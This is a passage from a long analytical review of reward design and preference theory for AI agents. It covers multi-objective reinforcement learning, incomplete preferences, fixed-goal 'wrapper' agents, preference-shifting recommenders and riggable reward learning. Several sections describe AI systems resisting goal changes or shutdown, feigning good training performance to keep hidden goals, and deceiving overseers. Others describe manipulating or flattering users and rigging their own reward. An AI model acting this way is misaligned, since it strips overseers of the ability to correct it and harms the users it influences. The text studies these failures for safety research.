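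In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks of this sort that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one. A designer can therefore check a task before training if the environment is finite and the designer knows exactly how it works.

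The other four axioms also exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. For example, a judge violates the completeness axiom if they cannot rank a gain in justice against a loss of mercy and are not indifferent between the two.

People with several objectives may also violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same alternative into two options doesn't change which is better. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants it to earn as much as possible without running down its battery on average. Plan A earns 2 a day and leaves the battery level unchanged. Plan B earns 4 but drains the battery by 2 units, so the owner has to choose A. Now suppose the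 taxi spends half its days, chosen at random, on plan C, which earns nothing and adds 2 units. Mixing A with C earns 1 a day on average. Mixing B with C earns 2 and leaves the battery level unchanged on average, so the owner prefers the mix with B.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to conclude that objectives with constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. But the owner's wishes are easy to understand, so one could also conclude that this notion of a goal is too narrow.

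### Trade-offs fixed in advance

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with a scalar reward can maximise only one objective or one fixed combination of several. Either way, someone settles the trade-off before the agent acts. Silver and colleagues see no problem, since a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". This is true of fixed weights, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that giving an agent several rewards with fixed weights is equivalent to giving it their weighted sum. However, some good compromises do not have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights.

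Suppose a household robot does small jobs on two floors every evening. If it stays downstairs, it completes 10 jobs there and none upstairs, which we can write as (10, 0). If it stays upstairs, the result is (0, 10). If it serves both floors, it loses time on the stairs and completes only 4 jobs on each, or (4, 4).

If downstairs jobs have weight w and upstairs jobs have weight 1 − w, the three plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For the plan that serves both floors to win, w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible. If the robot could manage (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select that plan. A weighted sum can therefore select some compromises, but never one that falls below the straight line between two extremes.

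Yet (4, 4) is the right choice if people on both floors need help every evening. The robot could also toss a coin each evening to decide which floor to stay on. It would then average (5, 5), but each evening one floor would get no help. The table compares the plans on three criteria.

| Plan | Average jobs (downstairs, upstairs) | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Average of each evening's smaller total | Smaller of the two averages |
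|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay downstairs | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay upstairs | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve both floors | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At equal weights, tossing the coin only ties with staying on one floor, so training could just as well produce a robot that never goes upstairs. At any other weights, staying on one of the floors is better than tossing the coin.

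The last two columns both combine the objectives by taking the smaller number, but at different points. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard names for the two approaches. The expected scalarised return combines the objectives within each run and then averages over runs. The scalarised expected return averages each objective over runs and then combines the averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but when taking the smaller number, it affects whether serving both floors is better than tossing a coin. A designer who asks for "balance" therefore has to specify whether they mean balance within each run or between the averages.

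Even if suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find, because a small change in weights may change the agent's behaviour greatly. Vamplew and colleagues report from their work on avoiding side effects that, for some problems, tuning an agent to behave safely was much harder and slower with one reward than with several.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer could look for a reward function other than a weighted sum that favours the right plan. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine the limits of this approach. They count a reward function as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does.

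This is a demanding standard. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a designer could give 0 for every action that policy takes and −1 for every other action. This works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But the designer would have to know the best policy already, and the reward would be little help in judging which of two imperfect policies is better. Skalse and Abate point out that training in a complex environment usually produces an imperfect policy, so the rest of the ranking matters.

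Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove that a Markov reward can express such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those returns. The rule in the table's last column, which ranks plans by the smaller of their two averages, doesn't meet this condition. Under any scalar reward, the expected return from tossing the coin is halfway between the expected returns from staying downstairs and staying upstairs. The rule ranks those two plans equally, so a scalar reward that expressed it would have to give all three plans the same expected return. But the rule ranks the coin toss above the other two, because its smaller average is 5 and theirs is 0.

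The same theorem rules out using a single reward function to give one objective strict priority over another, to count how many objectives reach a threshold, or to maximise one objective once another has reached a minimum. The exceptions are trivial. For instance, if one floor got fewer jobs whatever the robot did, the designer could reward jobs on that floor alone.

**Risk.** Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. The guaranteed 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble's utility averages about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of steps alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.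 Taking square roots preserves the ranking but changes returns in a different way, so no Markov reward can turn every return into its square root.

The reason is that the right choice may depend on the past. Suppose an agent has already earned 20 when it meets the same gamble, and ignore discounting. Taking the certain 5 gives √25 = 5, while the gamble gives the average of √31 and √20, about 5.02. So the agent should gamble, although it should refuse if it has earned nothing. Under a Markov reward, the best action depends only on the present state, so an agent whose state omits past earnings cannot choose correctly in both cases.

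Silver and his co-authors list risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent. Markov rewards generally cannot represent such utilities, though Skalse and Abate note exceptions. For example, if all the reward comes at the end of a run, the designer can replace each final reward with its square root. That requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new function may not work in a different environment.

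Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be instructed to always remain *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it goes back. A designer who knows the house can list the places from which the robot cannot return, such as the bottom of a steep step, and penalise entering them. But no single reward function does this correctly in every house. If somebody installs a ramp beside the step, the robot can get back up and the penalty is no longer right.

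This result is weaker than the other two because an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the forbidden places defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unmapped environments. Their objection would matter little in a single warehouse whose layout never changes.

None of these theorems measures how badly an agent does when its reward only approximates the task, and Skalse and Abate leave that question open. The damage can be severe in the two-floor example, where a robot trained with equal weights may give one floor no help.

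### Rewards that depend on the past

One reply is to keep the reward a single number but let it depend on everything that has happened so far. The designer could score each evening by the smaller of its two job totals and reward the robot whenever that score rises. Serving both floors would earn a total reward of 4, and the other plans would earn 0. Bowling and colleagues proved that this approach works for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, including the cautious gambler's.

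The drawback is that this takes memory, and Vamplew and colleagues add that learning may be slow. In their example, one objective has to reach a threshold by the end of a run, but it may do so and later fall below it, so the agent gets no reward until the run is over. Rewarding each rise in the score would help in the two-floor example, but only partly. A robot that began with four jobs downstairs would get no reward for them, because its upstairs total would still be zero.

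History-dependent rewards are also no better than Markov ones for rules about *averages*, such as making the smaller of the two as high as possible. The coin-toss argument applies to any scalar score for a whole run, however complicated, because the expected score of a coin toss is always halfway between the scores of its two outcomes.

Designers can often make such a reward Markov again by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. The state at the second junction could record which way the robot turned at the first. The gambler's state could include its earnings, and the household robot's state could include both job totals. This gives the agent more states to learn about. If each total runs from 0 to 10, the household robot might have to learn what to do in 121 versions of every location, and a third floor would raise this to 1,331.

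For modal tasks, the agent needs a different kind of additional information, namely what it could do next. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent, alongside its main task, learns to estimate how well it could return to the start from each state. The reward for a step depends on this estimate, so nobody has to list the dangerous states in advance. They have not implemented the method, so we do not know how well it would work.

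A written rule such as "the smaller of the two totals" is easy to inspect, perhaps easier than a set of weights, because a reader can see what it protects. An inspector can learn much less from the rewards alone. A reward of 0 could mean that the robot did nothing or that it did ten jobs on one floor and none on the other, and the inspector would need the separate totals to tell which.

### Keeping the rewards separate

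Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose using multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and a utility function that specifies how to combine them. The agent still compares policies using a single number, but it computes that number from the separate returns. The utility function can be a weighted sum, the smaller of two averages or a strict order of priority, so this method can express rules about averages that no scalar reward can.

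However, the designer still has to choose the rule for combining the objectives, or leave the choice to somebody else. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the second approach to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. It uses the Pareto set, which contains every policy that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. A person can then choose a policy from the set.

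The set still depends on what the vector measures. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* uses average returns and allows random policies. If the household robot may toss a coin, it averages (5, 5), which beats the (4, 4) it gets from serving both floors every evening. The plan that serves both floors then drops out of the set, and the person choosing would never see it. To keep that plan, the designer would have to record each evening's results separately.

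Vector rewards also take more computation. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual methods need more computation as the number of reward functions grows, and that they generally cannot handle infinitely many. Vamplew and colleagues add that researchers have put much less effort into making these methods efficient than they have for scalar rewards. But an agent with vector rewards can learn policies for many possible weightings at once. If the price of fuel rises, a self-driving car can switch to a policy it has already learned that uses less fuel, whereas a car trained on a single combined reward has to learn again.

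Separate rewards make it easier to examine the trade-off, both before and after the agent acts. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent first finds the best policies for different utility functions, and an overseer selects one. After the agent has used it, the overseer reviews the results and can choose another policy or add an objective. The agent can also report how each alternative would have affected each objective. For example, a robot might report that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting somebody. An agent that had received only the combined reward could report only that turning left scored higher.

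Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable agent might deceive its overseers or act in ways too complex for them to follow. Even with the household robot, an inspector who saw only the scores could miss problems that the objectives don't cover. The result (10, 0) would show that the robot had neglected the upstairs floor, but not that it had kept everyone awake, because nobody had made noise one of the objectives.

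## Does describing an agent by one utility function hide conflict inside it?

The household robot's designers knew it had two objectives because they chose both. Someone who watches a finished agent sees only its choices, and often summarises them with one utility function. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, such a summary exists only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with competing objectives may have incomplete preferences.

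### Refusing to trade either way

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described an agent that is offered swaps for its pizza. It will trade plain cheese for pepperoni or mushroom, and it will trade any of these for a pizza with both toppings. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can make money by leading this agent through a circle of trades, because it trades only for something it prefers and its preferences contain no cycle.

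Wentworth describes such an agent with a weak utility function. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a preference. To build one, we can list the options so that each comes after every option the agent likes less, and use its position as its score. This might give cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Swapping the scores of pepperoni and mushroom works just as well, because the agent prefers neither to the other. Anyone who took either set of scores for an ordinary utility function would wrongly expect the agent to trade the lower-scored topping for the higher-scored one.

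With only these four pizzas, we could instead give pepperoni and mushroom the same score and call the agent indifferent. An indifferent agent that needs some small gain before it swaps would make the same choices. This stops working if we add pepperoni with extra cheese, which the agent prefers to ordinary pepperoni but still won't give up mushroom to get. Mushroom would then need the same score as both pepperoni pizzas, whose scores have to differ. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness: the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They argue that a utility function can describe the agent whenever the pattern is absent.

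### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth models the pizza agent as a committee of two members, each with an ordinary utility function. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee accepts a swap only if it makes neither member worse off. Both accept a pizza with both toppings, but one vetoes any swap between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth argues that, with enough members, such a committee can reproduce any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. When the preferences are complete, one member is enough.

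Decision theorists have long used a similar representation. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops the completeness axiom from a standard set of axioms and finds that the agent's preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

The committee is a model of the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not contain separate, conflicting parts. In some systems, such as the financial markets that originally interested Wentworth, the parts are real. Each trader may maximise a utility function, but the market's response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, so the market as a whole may behave like a committee.

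### Telling conflict from indifference

If an agent won't swap A for B or B for A, an observer can find out why by slightly improving one option. Suppose a committee has two members who disagree about A and B, and an improved version of A, called A+, is 0.5 better for both of them.

| Option | Value to member 1 | Value to member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| A+ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that is indifferent between A and B now gives up B for A+, because A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B. The committee still refuses. Member 1 would gain 1.5, but member 2 would fall from 2 to 1.5 and vetoes the swap.

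The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the same test in *There are no coherence theorems* and calls the improvement a "sweetening". If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten $1 bills, adding an eleventh bill to one will make you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

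A refusal alone doesn't prove that there is a gap. The agent might be reluctant to swap anything, or the improvement might be too small for it to notice. The observer can rule out both explanations by giving the agent A and offering A+. The committee accepts because both members gain 0.5, while an agent that is reluctant to swap or doesn't notice improvements of this size refuses this offer too.

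The observer can also increase the improvement until the agent accepts it. Member 2 stops objecting once A is better by 1, so this committee's gap is fairly narrow. Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2022) introduces more general measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, with separate measures for its beliefs and its tastes.

Gambles can also reveal conflict. Suppose the committee has an option C, worth 1.4 to each member. It won't trade C for A, because member 2 would lose, or for B, because member 1 would lose. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 1.5 on average to each member, so the committee gives up C for the toss. An agent that satisfied all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would prefer the toss to C only if it preferred A or B to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats the committee's behaviour as a drawback of incomplete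 preferences. Its "Negative Dominance" axiom forbids preferring one gamble to another without preferring any outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. The paper proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence.

### What one score per option misses

Researchers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to an agent's choices give each option one score. Suppose they force the committee to choose between pairs of options, and it tosses a coin whenever its members disagree. It picks A over B half the time, A+ over B half the time, and A+ over A every time. No set of scores fits this, because B would have to tie with both A and A+. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B midway between the other two:

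| Comparison | Committee's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ chosen over A | 100% | 82% |
| A+ chosen over B | 50% | 68% |
| B chosen over A | 50% | 68% |

Someone who saw only the scores would think that the agent mildly preferred A+ to B and B to A, and sometimes made mistakes. The conflict is visible in the original choices, but only because the researchers included A+. If they had compared only A and B, they would have seen the agent choose each 50% of the time and could not have told a gap from indifference.

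*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attributes this problem to how researchers collect human preferences for training AI systems. They generally make people pick one of two options and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look irrational. Some tests do allow other answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, language models facing a moral dilemma may reply "Equal" or "Depends".

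Defenders of the completeness axiom often reply that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports. If a preference is only a tendency to choose, an agent that always makes a choice seems to have no gaps in its preferences. Thornley answers that an agent forced to choose may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. The example supports him, because the committee and an indifferent agent choose differently once A+ is available.

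*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option a range, with an upper and a lower utility, instead of a single score. It shows that, with a suitable outside variable (an "instrument"), researchers can sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone in a population has complete preferences, even if they know only the totals for each choice. The paper applies its methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

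Ranges still lose some information. In the committee's case, A and B both run from 1 to 2, and A+ runs from 1.5 to 2.5. If one option counts as better only when its whole range is above the other's, A+ does not count as better than A, though both members prefer it. To predict that preference, an observer needs to know which value belongs to which member.

### Does the conflict last?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that a capable agent won't keep incomplete preferences because they would leave it worse off by its own standards. They usually illustrate this with a "money pump", a series of offers that has this result. Thornley discusses one that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. An agent has A and no preference between A and B, so it might trade A for B. It also has no preference between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A, so it might then trade B for A−. It would then have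 something it likes less than A, and this could happen even if it knew all the offers in advance.

Wentworth's committee avoids this because it refuses the first swap. Agents that fill gaps in their preferences by choosing arbitrarily are at risk, but Thornley points out that their preferences never force them to make both swaps. He proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent would refuse A− and keep B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred A− to B. He shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

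Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember its past choices. An agent that gave up A to get B refuses A−, while an agent that had B from the start may accept A−. An observer who sees only what the agent has now and what it is offered will find its choices inconsistent.

A committee that avoids losses can still miss gains. Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, and *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the argument that changed his mind. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap.

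| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half the evenings they start with mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. They refuse every time, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up these two vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.

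The agreement can also leave David worse off. If they start with mushroom on only a quarter of evenings, he gives up anchovy too often, and his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the two sign the agreement. If David has a one in three chance of losing his veto, they eat anchovy as often as before on average, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

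After the draw, a single utility function describes the pair. If David has lost his veto, the ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. If he has kept it, we can give pepperoni and anchovy the same score. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a deal is available whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, so a system with such preferences has an incentive to complete them.

The paper presents the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and lists several weaknesses. The argument assumes that John and David think about the future when they sign the agreement but not when they consider a swap. They also need the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they might not agree on the odds of the draw. Finally, the agreement must be binding, because one of them would sometimes want his veto back.

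Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a different rule, under which the agent looks ahead and compares whole plans. It rules out any plan that it ranks below another plan that is available now or was available earlier, and chooses freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. If John and David were a single agent following this rule, it would reject the plan of keeping both vetoes, because giving them up is better for both on average. It would then get the benefit of the agreement without changing its preferences.

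Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that considers one offer at a time and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If its preferences are strongly incomplete, this agent misses gains, which gives it a reason to complete its preferences. Petersen and Thornley assume agents that can plan ahead, remember what they turned down, and take either of two incomparable options, so they can get those gains without completing their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and Petersen, and notes that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be completed without contradicting those it already has.

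Wentworth raised a further objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. Once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so Wentworth thinks the rule merely completes them at the start. Petersen disagrees, and gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. But if we put it back at the start, it may walk the other way, so it never came to prefer either one to the other.

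Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly because Petersen asks which options the agent considers acceptable at the outset, while Wentworth asks how it will behave from then on. An observer can study both questions by running the agent several times from the same starting point. In a single run, the agent may look as if it is following one utility function, but several runs can show that it chooses differently each time.

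*The shutdown problem*, which Thornley has since updated, suggests training AI agents to have a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources to prevent its shutdown. An agent with complete preferences can't have this gap. Suppose it prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to a long run in which it earns $1. It can then be indifferent between a given short run and at most one of the two long runs, so it must have a preference between the short run and the other.

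If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, Thornley's agents might lose the gap in their preferences that makes them safe. Petersen's results are only partly reassuring. When his agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, its earlier choices may force it to favour one of two incomparable options. He proves a limit on this for the case without chance events. If the options fall into groups and can be compared only within a group, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. But these results concern idealised agents and don't show whether training would produce an agent that follows Petersen's rule.

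### When one function is enough

Petersen gives an example of how a single utility function can look correct and then fail. An agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. When it can choose from A, A+ and B, it sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B, but never A. A utility function that gives A+ and B the same score, and A a lower one, predicts this. When the agent chooses from A+, B and B+, the same function predicts that it will always pick B+, because B+ is better than B and B scores the same as A+. But the agent still sometimes picks A+.

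A single function is therefore enough to predict choices from a fixed set of options without strong incompleteness, such as the original four pizzas. It is also enough if the members have made a binding agreement that completes their preferences, or if every available change benefits all of them. In these cases the conflict may still exist, but it doesn't affect what the agent does.

The function becomes unreliable when somebody adds an option, or when the agent's choices depend on what it already has or has turned down. It also doesn't show what will happen if the balance between the objectives shifts. If member 2 of the committee loses its veto, the committee will give up B for A+, though neither member values anything differently. An observer who knows both members' utilities can work this out in advance, but one who has only a single score for each option would have to watch the committee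 choose again and fit new scores.

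## What follows if the objective can change?

The committee's members never changed what they valued, even when one lost its veto. Writers on advanced AI often assume that a whole agent's values stay fixed too. In the 2022 post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked them to justify this assumption.

### Must a capable agent have a fixed goal?

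The assumption is that the agent has a single, constant terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and that nothing inside the agent can question or revise it. The goal belongs to an outer layer, or "wrapper", that decides when to use the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and plays chess for prize money to buy wire. It wins because of its chess routine, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose a move. But nothing the routine learns can change what the agent wants.

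Nostalgebraist objects that people don't have fixed goals. Their goals change, they often welcome the change, and they still became far more capable than other apes. The objection is to the assumption that goals are fixed, not that they are consistent. A pizza committee with permanent vetoes has incomplete preferences, but they don't change, so the assumption would still cover it. Nostalgebraist worries that an agent with a wrapper would be very hard to correct, whereas one without might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion.

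One reply is that a capable agent will protect whatever goal it has. If somebody offers to make the paperclip agent want staples instead, it will refuse, because it judges the offer by its present goal and the change would lead to fewer paperclips. nostalgebraist answers that this is true, but that it explains only why an agent would keep a fixed goal, not how it came to have one.

Defenders of the assumption extend the argument to agents whose goals vary. An agent that wanted paperclips on weekdays and staples at weekends might melt down the week's paperclips every Saturday. Both goals would do better under a permanent compromise, much as John and David did better once they had settled their vetoes. Vladimir Nesov suggested another route to fixed goals in the discussion of nostalgebraist's follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). He argued that even if the first advanced agents have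 no fixed goal, they may build agents that do, because such agents are the most efficient at getting things done.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues instead that training favours a single goal. Training keeps adjusting an agent until its behaviour needs little correction. A rule of thumb that earns high reward in one environment may fail in another, and if the environments vary enough, every such rule fails somewhere. Then only an agent that pursues the reward directly would need no further correction. Any other goal would use time and resources, so training would gradually remove it.

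A commenter on that essay objected that an agent might want something else entirely and still do well in training, because it understands that a low score would lead to changes in its goal. Performance in training would not distinguish this agent from one that wanted the reward. The commenter also doubted that the claim could be tested, since it predicts nothing if its defenders answer every counterexample by saying the environments were not varied enough.

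The opposing view is that agents learn many values, which apply only in certain situations. Turner, commenting on nostalgebraist's follow-up, gave the example of a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally. Faced with a machine that could turn the child's brain into Napoleon's, the parent might realise that their love depends on the child staying recognisably the same. Turner would say that the parent has learned to describe their values more accurately, not that the values have changed.

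His example shows how hard it can be to tell whether an objective has changed. If an agent pursues A in the morning and B in the afternoon, an observer could say it has two successive goals, or one fixed goal, "A before noon and B after". Charlie Steiner made the similar point in the same discussion that a designer can program an agent's values to develop over time, and the result is still equivalent to some fixed goal. It is more useful to ask what can change the agent's behaviour, and whether the agent would try to prevent that change.

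An agent whose goals can change isn't necessarily safer. Donald Hobson imagined one that maximises paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then maximises staples. Its goal can change, but not in response to an argument. People who want agents with changeable goals want those goals to change for good reasons, which is a much narrower requirement.

Neither side has much evidence. The human example shows that an agent can become very capable without a wrapper, but not that training will produce such agents. Experiments are needed to find out how far values persist through successive stages of training. But some consequences of a changing objective can be worked out mathematically, beginning with the case where the person an agent serves changes their mind.

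### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences with a parameter θ that selects the current reward function, R_θ. The agent's actions can affect the next value of θ.

Suppose a system chooses what to show a user for ten steps. At first the user values each step of news at 1 and each step of gossip at 0. After one step of gossip, these values change permanently to 0 for news and 3 for gossip.

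If the system shows only news, the values never change and the total is 10. If it shows only gossip, the total depends on which reward function we use:

- By the reward in force at each step, the first step of gossip scores 0 and the other nine score 3 each, which makes 27.
- By the initial reward, every step scores 0, so the total is 0.
- By the final reward, every step scores 3, including the first, which makes 30.

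A system that maximises the reward in force at each step will therefore show gossip, even though the user didn't want it at the start. Gossip has an advantage only because it changes the user. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks are close to this case, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the usual way of training language models on human judgements to maximising the final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information from them.

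Even when the state includes θ, we still have to choose which values to use to score each step, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table applies them to our example, assuming that the user's values would stay the same without the system and that showing nothing is always worth 0.

| Standard | Values used to score each step | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
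| Real-time reward | Those in force at that step | Gossip | Often rewards changing the user |
| Final reward | Those the user ends up with | Gossip | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the user started with | News | Can lock in early values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | News | Gives no credit for helping the user develop better values |
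| Constrained real-time reward | Those in force, but the system may not alter how they develop | News | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those in force, looking only one step ahead | News | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to hold | Either | Often permits only inaction |

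The initial reward looks safe here only because the user starts out preferring news. If the user started out preferring gossip and later came to prefer news, the system would try to change them back. A system can even score higher on the initial reward by changing the person's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that maximised his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

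How far ahead the system plans also matters. If each step is scored by the reward in force at the time, gossip earns 3(H − 1) over H steps and news earns H. News earns more over one step, by 1 to 0, but gossip earns more over two or more, starting at 3 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments without chance where the person's values can change only once. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

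Longer planning is sometimes safer. Clickbait may please users at first but make them distrust the recommendations later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead can account for the later loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. From the plans that pass, it keeps only the Pareto set, counting each set of values as a separate objective. In our example, this allows news, gossip or any mixture of the two, because neither ever has a negative value. If the user had initially valued gossip at −1 instead of 0, ten steps of gossip would score −10 by the initial reward and fail the test, but five steps of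 each would still pass. When the sets of values conflict more strongly, doing nothing may be the only plan left.

All eight standards have flaws, and better information about the user wouldn't remove them, since Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every R_θ and how θ changes. Their examples are very simple, but one example is enough to show that a standard can fail. The numbers also leave out what the preferences are for, which matters to most people. If our example used classical music instead of gossip, many readers would think that the system had done the user a favour.

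### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that doesn't yet know which objective to pursue may have a similar incentive, even if nobody's values change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings 1.

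Suppose the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own reward function, so it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by 1 whichever career was right, because it would still get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if it asked the father. But this penalty makes asking the mother worse under *both* reward functions, so the child gives up reward with certainty to get the answer it wants.

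Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can affect the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise, the process is unriggable, and an agent that maximises the reward it expects to learn never accepts a certain loss of reward.

An agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may press a button that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. With or without the button, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

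A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, μ is a possible environment, and the sum runs over all of them. The agent's experience tells it which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward. If the child knows that its parents agree, but not what they think, asking either parent reveals the same fact and the process is uninfluenceable. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be banking or medicine, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of each career is 50%, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent settles the matter.

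One way to make any process uninfluenceable is to use a hypothetical question. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function they write on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent could influence its objective by writing on the paper first. If they instead tell it to maximise the function they *would have written* had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper.

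Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with the father close by and the mother further away. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent treats the first answer it gets as final, and averages the two reward functions if it hasn't asked either parent. The counterfactual agent pursues the career that the mother would recommend if it went straight to her. The experimenters count her answer as correct, and the table gives each agent's reward by that measure.

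| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
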